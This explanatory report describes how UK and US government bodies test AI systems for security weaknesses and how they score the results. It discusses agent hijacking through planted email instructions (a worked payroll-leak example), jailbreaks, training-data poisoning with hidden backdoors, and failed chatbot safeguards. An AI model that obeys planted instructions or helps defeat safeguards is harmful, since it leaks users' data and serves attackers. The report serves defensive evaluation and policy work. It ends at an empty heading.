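# How governments test AI systems for security weaknesses

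## What an AI security test examines and which government bodies run them

An AI security test is an organised attempt to make an AI system fail. Testers play people who want the system to leak private files, help with a crime or work against its user, and they record how often they succeed and how much effort it takes. AI companies run these tests on their own products. Since 2023 governments have run them too, mainly through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became CAISSI in autumn 2026.

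Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to go through the morning's email and draft replies. In one message, a stranger asks a routine question about an invoice, then instructs the assistant to send the company's payroll file to an outside address. The assistant, which has access to the company's files and outgoing mail, sends the file and then drafts the replies. The worker sees only the replies.

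The stranger is the attacker here, and attacked an agent just by sending an email, without having a password or breaking into anything. An agent is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer set by training it on data. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public notice asking for outside advice, defines an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools and lets it take actions. According to the notice, some agents run with almost no human oversight.

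Most models also have safeguards to stop them from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse such requests and add filters and account checks around it. But a model that reliably refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still send out the payroll, because forwarding files is a routine task for office agents and isn't harmful in itself. To prevent that, the company needs other protections, such as giving the agent fewer permissions or having a person approve outgoing attachments.

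### The main kinds of weakness

The email attack is an example of agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent reads so that the agent does the attacker's task. Researchers also call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never types anything into the agent directly. The instructions could also be planted in a web page or a shared document. The damage depends on the agent's permissions. Without access to files and outgoing mail, the assistant in the example could have done little more harm than writing a misleading draft.

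In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who words or arranges requests to get past the model's safeguards and obtain help it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests, so it is far more useful to an attacker than one that unlocks a single answer. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its publications, includes an automated technique from February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

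Data poisoning happens earlier, while the developer is training the model. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, sometimes only when a particular trigger appears in the input. This hidden response is called a backdoor, and a tester who does not know the trigger may miss it. In October 2025, after joint work with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, AISI reported that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. Developers can also plant backdoors, and CAISI lists models with intentional backdoors as a separate risk.

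Someone who steals a model's weights hardly needs a jailbreak, because they can run the model on their own machines, without the company's filters and account checks, and retrain it to stop refusing. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a presidential memo of June 2026 directed US agencies to guard frontier models (the most advanced ones) and their data centres from foreign adversaries. Anyone can run and retrain an open-weight model in the same way without stealing it, because the developer has already published the weights.

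The remaining weakness is ordinary software bugs, which are much older than AI. An agent runs on software with logins, databases and network connections, and any of these can have bugs. CAISI gives faulty authentication and memory management as examples. An attacker who can log in as the office worker doesn't need to send a deceptive email. CAISI left such bugs out of its notice to concentrate on risks that come from having a model inside the system. These include the risk that a model does damage by pursuing the wrong objective, even though nobody has attacked or tampered with it.

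### Why ordinary software testing does not settle the matter

Software engineers have good methods for finding ordinary bugs, but these methods work less well on language models. Engineers write down an input and the correct output, run the program and compare the two. Ordinary software that passes a test today will normally pass it tomorrow, and a fix usually holds, but both are less certain with a language model.

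One reason is that instructions and data reach a model through the same input. A well-built database program keeps its commands separate from the text that customers type, so it will only store whatever a customer enters in the name field. A language model receives the developer's rules, the worker's request and the stranger's email as one stretch of text, and only its training separates the parts to act on from the parts to read. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, writes in *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025) that generative AI "cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions". Developers have tried to train their models to give the developer's rules priority over anything in an email. This can make hijacking less likely, but it relies on a learned tendency that sometimes fails.

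Outputs also vary from run to run because most systems choose each word partly at random, so the same email may fail once and succeed the next time. If an attack works one time in twenty, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail and may well record the system as secure. An attacker can send twenty emails at almost no cost, and if each try is independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

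The number of possible inputs also makes AI systems hard to test. A message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10,000¹⁰⁰ forms, a 1 followed by 400 zeros. Most of those are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to list. Ordinary programs also have enormous numbers of possible inputs, but an engineer can often read the code, see, for example, that it treats every name under fifty letters alike, and test only a few of them. Nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way, and a small change of wording can change the output. So when a system withstands a list of known attacks, the tester still knows rather little about how it would handle a new one.

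This is why security evaluations rely on red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers and adapt their methods to the system they are testing. A good red team finds weaknesses that no fixed list contains, but it cannot show that none remain. GAO notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, and others have found that nobody can fully secure any AI system. It also mentions researchers who said they had bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release.

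### The AI system as target and as tool

So far, the AI system has been the target of the attack. Governments also worry that people will use AI to attack other people's computers, and they test for this under confusingly similar names. A government body's "cyber evaluation" of a new model usually measures how well the model can hack, not how easily a stranger's email could make the model act against its user.

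GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) gives an example of AI as a tool: in February 2026, an attacker with little skill reportedly used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with stolen passwords. AISI evaluated the same danger by testing the hacking skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in simulated cyber-attacks of many steps. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of them from start to finish. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers AI as the target. It describes a contest in which CAISI and its partners, including the AI security company Gray Swan, had participants attack AI agents.

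High scores mean different things in the two kinds of test. A high score on a hacking challenge means that the model is a capable tool, and so perhaps a dangerous one. Hijacking tests usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim, so a high rate means that the system is vulnerable. A model can be very good at hacking and still be easy to hijack. The tests are also set up differently, because a capability evaluation is designed to draw out the model's best performance, while a security evaluation needs an attacker.

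In a jailbreak test, the model is both a target and a tool, because the attacker defeats its safeguards in order to use it. How much a successful jailbreak matters therefore depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing, which only a capability evaluation can measure.

### The testing bodies and their powers

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and says it has over 100 technical staff. It tests both what models can do and how well their safeguards work. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as "not a regulator", said it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and left responsibility for release decisions with the companies.

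AISI still has no regulatory powers. When asked in July 2025 whether the government would give it statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no standalone AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). AISI can test a public product as any customer can, but it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Developers often give that consent. AISI reports "priority access to top models" and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration.

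NIST records that CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as "Super Intelligence" (SI) is the US administration's current term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, such as help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for security vulnerabilities and backdoors in US adversaries' AI systems.

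CAISI's remit expressly calls for evaluating security vulnerabilities in adversaries' AI systems, but for American systems it lists evaluating capabilities and writing security guidelines. In practice, CAISI has also looked for vulnerabilities in American systems. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* describes work with Anthropic that uncovered ways past the company's safety mechanisms, which Anthropic then patched. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

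CAISI did all this without legal force behind it. Transformer's 2026 commentary *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* complains that no statute sets out the office's duties and that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to heed it. The article says AISI has more influence inside its own government, though it also lacks regulatory powers.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, joined a federal taskforce on testing AI models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its role has grown since June 2026 under an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The NSA's director now decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests that examine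 AI as a tool. Developers may choose to give the government early access to these models, and the order creates no licensing requirement. But a company cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

How much testing the NSA does is unclear. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). He did not name any company that had supplied a model before release. By then, the White House had told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models.

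GAO, an unusual member of this group, audits federal agencies and advises Congress. It has no regulatory authority over AI companies, but it did not need any to run its own security test. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports covert testing in which investigators used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) identifies the platforms as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and reports that their safeguards failed to prevent the investigators from developing detailed plans. A covert tester sees what an ordinary customer would see, and the company cannot prepare for the test. But such a tester cannot examine a model before its release, when the developer could still fix a problem without exposing customers to it.

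The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government AI institutes from several countries, including Britain and the United States. The US Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco, when it had an earlier name. The network is a forum for working out methods and cannot force a developer to hand over a model. Its members have published a list of key practices and open questions in AI evaluation. In July 2026 they met in Seoul to continue outlining international best practice.

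## Choosing what to test: risk frameworks and lists of known attacks

There are hundreds of ways to attack the office assistant from the email example, so a team with a few weeks to test it has to decide which attacks matter most. Published documents can narrow the choice. Attack taxonomies list what can go wrong with an AI system, process frameworks describe how an organisation should find and manage its risks, and laws and standards set out what developers must do. These documents don't fully specify a test. For agent hijacking, for example, together they explain what it is and who is responsible for preventing it, but not how many times to try it or what success rate is too high.

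### Catalogues of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's catalogue of attacks, numbered AI 100-2. Its six authors include staff of AISI and of CAISI's predecessor, so some of them work for the bodies that test for these attacks. Hamin and colleagues (2026) have drafted a new edition, which is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

The 2025 edition separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text or images. It then sorts attacks by when they happen (during training or after release), what the attacker wants, what the attacker can control, and how much the attacker knows about the model. An attack is "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and "black-box" if the attacker knows almost nothing about it.

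The most useful of these headings for a tester is control, because it determines where the test has to begin. An attacker who controls some of the training data can poison the model. Query access, which every customer has, is enough for a jailbreak. Model control is the ability to change the weights, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model has. Agent hijacking requires only "resource control", the ability to change something the model will read. The stranger in the example had resource control because anyone can email the company.

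Vassilev and colleagues call hijacking indirect prompt injection and list it under three attacker goals. A planted instruction can stop the assistant from doing its job (an availability attack), make it mislead its user, for example with a false summary of an invoice (an integrity attack), or make it leak private data such as the payroll file. A test that counts only leaks will miss the first two, so a claim to have tested for prompt injection may cover only one of the three goals.

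MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a different kind of catalogue called ATLAS, an online database modelled on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of ordinary hacking methods. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning what an attacker is trying to achieve at each stage of an attack. The payroll email combines at least two techniques. It uses an indirect prompt injection to take over the assistant, then uses the assistant's own mail tool to get the file out. Testers can examine each step separately, which is useful because a company may be able to block the second even where it can't reliably prevent the first.

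ATLAS also gives some idea of how seriously to take each technique. In September 2025, MITRE added labels for the strength of the evidence behind each one, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research. Higher grades mean it has worked in a realistic demonstration or that real attackers have used it.

The database changes quickly. The September version had 66 techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide that cites MITRE's change log, counts 84 in the November 2025 version and mentions another update in February 2026. Evaluators who claim to cover ATLAS should therefore state which version they used.

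MITRE has begun to turn the ATLAS catalogue into something closer to a test. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works without continuous human oversight, to ATLAS techniques. It also looked for "chokepoints", the techniques that attackers rely on, and a team short of time might well start with those. In May, MITRE (2026) described scripted exercises for imitating attackers, including prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. A team can run these exercises against different models.

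The shortest catalogues come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its ranking of the ten most serious risks in web applications. It now publishes similar top-ten lists for applications built on language models and for agents. Prompt injection ranks first on the language model list, and "agent goal hijack" ranks first on the agent list. The language model list also includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more permissions than its task requires. A tester can often check for this without an attack by comparing what the assistant can do with what it needs to do.

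OWASP's rankings reflect expert opinion about the whole field, and the risks to a particular system may be different. For example, an assistant that reads only what its owner types has little exposure to hijacking, however high hijacking ranks on the list.

### Turning an entry into a test

To turn a catalogue into a test, the team needs a threat model: a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and time they have. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) suggests using ATLAS for this step because teams without a shared vocabulary tend to overlook risks or treat them as boxes to tick.

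For the office assistant, the threat model might describe a stranger who wants the payroll file, can email the company but can't log in, doesn't know which model the assistant uses, and will give up after a day. Testers can work out most of the test from this description. Because the attacker can send email but can't log in, they plant their instructions only in incoming email. An attack succeeds if the payroll file reaches an outside mailbox, and the testers have up to a day to revise attacks that fail. They can then set up a dummy mailbox with an invented payroll file, give the assistant its normal work, and count the runs in which the file gets out.

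The threat model also limits what the testers may look at. This stranger sees only what arrives in the outside mailbox, not the assistant's drafts. Testers who read the assistant's full record of its actions after every attempt are simulating a stronger attacker, and will probably succeed more often. That may be sensible, since it leaves a margin for error, but the testers should mention it when they publish the result.

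The same catalogue entry leads to different tests for different attackers. A dishonest colleague could edit shared documents as well as send email. A criminal group could buy the same assistant and practise on it for months. If the assistant runs on an open-weight model, the group could also download the model and study it in full. Vassilev and colleagues point out that some attacks developed on open-weight models also work on closed ones, so a closed model offers less protection than it seems to.

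An assistant might resist 99 out of 100 attempts by the stranger and still fail against the criminal group most of the time. Both results would be correct, but either would be misleading if reported without identifying the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can do.

### Managing the risk and rating it

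Process frameworks are meant to help an organisation decide what to do about a weakness, such as an assistant that can leak the company's payroll. The best known is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and has four functions. An organisation assigns responsibility and decides how much risk it will accept (Govern), works out what the system is for and what might go wrong (Map), assesses those risks (Measure) and deals with them (Manage).

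Security testing comes under Measure, where subcategory 2.7 calls for an organisation to evaluate and document "AI system security and resilience" as identified under Map. In the example, someone would first record under Map that the assistant reads strangers' email and can open the payroll. The company would then test the assistant under Measure 2.7 and decide under Manage whether to restrict it, withdraw it or accept the risk. NIST's companion profile for generative AI goes a little further and suggests red teaming for prompt injection. But either an afternoon of casual attempts or a two-month exercise by specialists could satisfy the wording of 2.7, provided it was documented.

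NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft covers three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI to defend computer networks, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first concerns AI as a target, so an organisation could follow much of the profile without testing whether its assistant follows instructions from outsiders. Slides for a January workshop on the profile (NIST, 2026) list related projects, including "control overlays" for agents. These overlays adapt NIST's existing catalogue of security measures to a particular kind of system.

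Process frameworks need a way to rank risks, usually by combining likelihood with impact. NIST's general guide to risk assessment, from 2012, rates each from very low to very high and uses a table to combine them into a single rating. It also splits likelihood into the chance that someone attempts an attack and the chance that the attempt does harm, and a security test can measure only the second.

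Suppose the testers find that one malicious email in twenty succeeds. A stranger who sends twenty then has, as before, about a 64% chance of getting the file. If the company thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that anybody will try this in a given year, the yearly risk of a leak is 0.1 × 0.64, or 6.4%. If a leak would cost £500,000, the expected loss is £32,000 a year.

The one-in-ten figure is the weak point because few companies have the records to estimate it. That is one reason they use words such as "moderate" and "high" instead. In NIST's table, a high impact with a moderate likelihood gives a moderate risk, and changing the likelihood to high makes the risk high. A published rating can therefore rise or fall because of a judgement about attackers' intentions that isn't based on the test.

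A risk rating can also fall while the model remains as easy to trick as before. If the company stops the assistant from emailing attachments to outsiders, the model may still try to follow the stranger's instructions just as often, but it can't email the payroll file. Readers should check whether a lower rating comes from a better model or tighter permissions, because a customer who restores the old permissions will also restore the risk.

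NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft guide to expressing technology risks, including AI risks, in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. Someone has to convert an attack success rate into those terms, and for agent hijacking there is little past data to base the conversion on.

### Laws and standards

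The strongest legal requirement is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. It requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names several attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't name prompt injection, but a stranger who takes over an assistant by sending it an email would seem to count as an unauthorised third party.

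Whether the law applies depends on what the system is for. An assistant that drafts routine replies would normally not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applications would, and an applicant could plant instructions in a CV. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

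The Act doesn't say what level of cybersecurity is "appropriate". It leaves most of the technical detail to European standards. If a developer follows an officially recognised standard, regulators will presume that the developer has met the requirements it covers.

The Act has separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". Since August 2025, these developers have been required to carry out adversarial testing and to protect both the model and the infrastructure it runs on. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers who follow the code state which kinds of attacker they intend to keep out, including insiders, and protect the model's weights from theft. Their safeguards should also withstand attempts to jailbreak the model.

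The code focuses on very large harms from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, large-scale cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. A leak of one company's payroll would not be on that scale, so a developer could meet the code's commitments even if an office product built on its model were easy to hijack.

The standards body ETSI has published baseline security requirements that cover a wider range of AI systems. They grew out of a voluntary UK government code and consist of 13 principles, which run from design to the end of a system's life. The standard binds only developers who choose to follow it or whose customers insist on it. Those developers must analyse the threats to their systems and test the systems before release, and the standard recommends using independent testers. The office assistant's developer would have to run some kind of security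 test, but it would decide what hijacking rate to tolerate, so the assistant could pass with a rate of 1% or 10%.

| Document | Edition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025; draft successor, November 2026 | Voluntary |
| MITRE ATLAS | Frequent updates, including one in February 2026 | Voluntary |
| OWASP top-ten lists | Language models, 2025 edition; agents, December 2025 | Voluntary |
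| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0, January 2023 | Voluntary |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law of 2024, amended in 2026 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Voluntary way to meet legal duties that began in August 2025 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | December 2025 | Voluntary |

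### What CAISI asked about agents

In July 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said NIST should shift from evaluating risks to developing standards and measurements, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. CAISI asked for outside advice on agent security six months later, in January 2026.

CAISI limited its request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as sending a message or deleting a file. It didn't want general advice on chatbots, or on people who use agents to carry out cyber-attacks. Its questions covered threats, defences, ways to restrict and monitor agents, and methods of assessment. It noted that not every threat applies to every agent, and asked how to assess the security of a particular agent and how mature the available methods were in research and in practice.

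CAISI also asked what documentation would help companies that build products on someone else's model, and which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities. A firm that sells an office assistant, for example, may know very little about how the model's developer trained it or which attacks the developer tried. A detailed list of the attacks that still work would help an attacker as much as it would help the firm.

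CAISI accepted responses until 9 March, and NIST has since issued several relevant documents. According to NIST (2026), the new draft of its attack taxonomy focuses on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them, which should help testers find the relevant entries. The draft is still a taxonomy, however, and NIST intends it as a basis for later standards and guides.

Other new documents cover how to respond when something goes wrong. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents. Its definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, so it excludes a hijacked assistant that sends out the payroll. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*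 (2026) also covers attacks on AI systems and reports plans to update NIST's general incident response guidelines.

### The missing pass mark

The main criticism of these documents is that they list risks but don't specify how to measure them or what score is good enough. Two companies could follow Measure 2.7 and report hijacking rates of 2% and 40%. A reader couldn't tell from the framework whether 2% was acceptable, or whether the first company had used a weaker attacker.

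Many practitioners want this gap filled. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. These experts ranked detailed specifications for high-quality red teaming as the second most cost-effective step and a risk management framework for agents as the fourth. The report also calls for standards that provide measurable security baselines. Some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and security audits, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand the company's market. The research organisation RAND had independent reviewers check for this kind of bias, but Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop.

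People with nothing to sell make the same complaint. In a foreword to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". Vassilev and colleagues themselves write that researchers' results on defences routinely can't be compared because the assumptions and methods differ. They decline to recommend any acceptable level of risk, saying it depends too much on the application.

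That is reasonable, because a 1% hijacking rate might be tolerable in an agent that suggests restaurants but not in one that can access payroll. Any fixed threshold could also soon become outdated, since an evaluation measures how a model holds up against the attacks known at the time. Vassilev and colleagues note that new defences often look very powerful but quickly fail against kinds of attack their designers had not foreseen. A product could therefore become unsafe within months of passing, even if nobody had changed it, and still be certified.

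Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompts will trigger that behaviour. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and said it supports continually monitoring and updating AI systems.

These are good arguments against leaving a threshold unchanged for years, but weaker arguments against having one. MITRE and OWASP already revise their lists as attacks change, and a standards body could revise a threshold in the same way. A system could also meet the threshold without being perfectly secure. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing remains worthwhile because closing off the easier attacks can make success require more effort or skill than many attackers have. The threshold could therefore be the amount of work that a specified attacker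 needs to get the payroll out. Until a standards body or regulator sets one, the organisation that builds or buys the agent has to choose its own, and it may be tempted to do so after seeing the results.

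## How a security test is set up differently from a capability test

An attack success rate depends partly on how the testers set up the model, and the right settings for a security test are often wrong for a capability test. Testers who want to know how well a model can hack switch off the filters that stop it from hacking. If they want to know whether a criminal could get help with hacking from the public product, they have to leave the filters on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a useful example because CAISI ran both kinds of test on one model and published its settings.

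### The four parts of the assessment

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly named Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI's report on the model is dated 8 July, and NIST published it on 17 July. The part on overall capabilities measures how well the model writes software, answers science questions and solves mathematics problems, and the part on cyber capabilities measures how well the model hacks.

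In the part on agent security, GLM-5.2 is the target. The model works as an office agent with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and CAISI plants instructions in them, much as the stranger did in the payroll email. In the part on safeguards, CAISI tests whether people can get the model's help with hacking or sensitive biology by asking outright or using a jailbreak.

CAISI used one benchmark, ExploitBench, to test both capability and safeguards. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a faulty copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. There are 16 milestones, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the percentage of available milestones the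 model reaches.

In the cyber part, CAISI used ExploitBench to see how far each model could get. In the safeguards part, it ran ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages the model completed, out of a maximum of 300, before the model or its filters stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused. A high number in the safeguards part means nothing stopped the model from helping, whereas in the cyber part it means the model is skilled.

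### Safeguards off or on

Closed models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have model-level safeguards (trained refusals) and system-level safeguards around the model. The system-level safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that scan the conversation for signs of misuse and can block it.

For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with the system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most these models could do. For the security and safeguard tests, it used Opus 4.8, two older Opus models and GPT-5.5 with the safeguards on, as they are for the public. It ran GLM-5.2 without added filters in all the tests, since people who download the model and run it themselves get it that way.

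If CAISI had left the filters on for the capability tests, it might have measured the filters instead of the models. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 has classifiers that pass hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, as one would expect if Opus 4.8 is answering the requests.

The same problem can affect ordinary science questions. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, and let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. The score was 93%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It fell to 56% when Vals counted the refusals as failures, although Fable 5's knowledge of science had not changed.

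The opposite mistake would have been to switch the filters off for the safeguard tests. CAISI would then have measured how easily people can misuse a version of Opus 4.8 that the public can't get. Either mistake would have made GLM-5.2, which has no system-level filters, look better by comparison. Leaving the filters on in the capability tests would have lowered the American models' scores towards GLM-5.2's, and switching them off in the safeguard tests would have made the American models appear to help criminals more often than they do in practice.

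Even CAISI's capability scores may be slightly too low. CAISI left the model-level safeguards on in every test, so a model may have refused a task it could have done. UK AISI met this problem when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

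Outside testers can't normally switch off a closed model's filters, so a capability test without filters needs the developer's help. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice by the purpose of the test. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a low hacking score means that the model lacks skill or that a filter stopped it.

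### The capability results and the combined scale

With the filters off, GLM-5.2 scored close to the American models on some benchmarks and far below them on others. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Writing exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
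| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

All four models get nearly all the science questions right, so those questions hardly distinguish them. PortBench is harder, and CAISI has kept its tasks private, so developers can't easily train their models on them. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

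To combine such different benchmarks, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to estimate both how able the students are and how hard the questions are. CAISI gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

In the formula CAISI used, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks to find the abilities and difficulties that best match the scores.

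It then converted the abilities to a points scale like the one used for chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so ten times the odds doesn't mean ten times the success rate. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91% of the time. If the weaker model solves a task 1% of the time, the stronger one solves it about 9% of the time.

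In an earlier evaluation in May 2026, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. A 460-point lead means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times higher, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

CAISI also uses the scale to express differences in months. GLM-5.2 was close to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in overall ability, and to Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cyber ability. UK AISI found a similar lag of four to seven months with its own tasks. GLM-5.2 was comparable to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and to the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune the tests for them.

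CAISI made no such scale for agent security or safeguards. One would be hard to make because the method works best when every model takes the same test, and a good attacker tailors the attacks to each model.

### Running the weights or using the developer's service

CAISI reached the American models through cloud services because their developers don't publish the weights. It downloaded a copy of GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers. Z.ai therefore couldn't change the copy during the test, and CAISI didn't have to send Z.ai its private test questions.

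The drawback is that the results may not apply to people who use GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service. CAISI warns that results could differ there, especially for security and safeguards, since Z.ai or another host may add its own filters. A company that buys an office assistant running on Z.ai's servers should therefore be cautious about applying CAISI's hijacking results to it.

Testers who run a model themselves can also set it up badly. CAISI used a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 that stores most numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. Compression can make a model less capable, and so can faulty settings or bugs in the software that runs it. To check for such problems, CAISI ran GPQA Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME 2026, for which Z.ai had published scores, and got matching results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,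 Evaluation and Science recommends the same check and says evaluators should investigate any large discrepancy.

An evaluator can reproduce a developer's scores and still reach a different conclusion about the model. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score for V4 Pro. But DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI's suggested about eight. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit the result.

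For GLM-5.2, CAISI could check its results against Z.ai's only for overall capabilities, because Z.ai published no results for cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. A matching science score means the model was probably running properly, but it doesn't confirm that the hijacking test was good.

### Averages, worst cases and attackers who adapt

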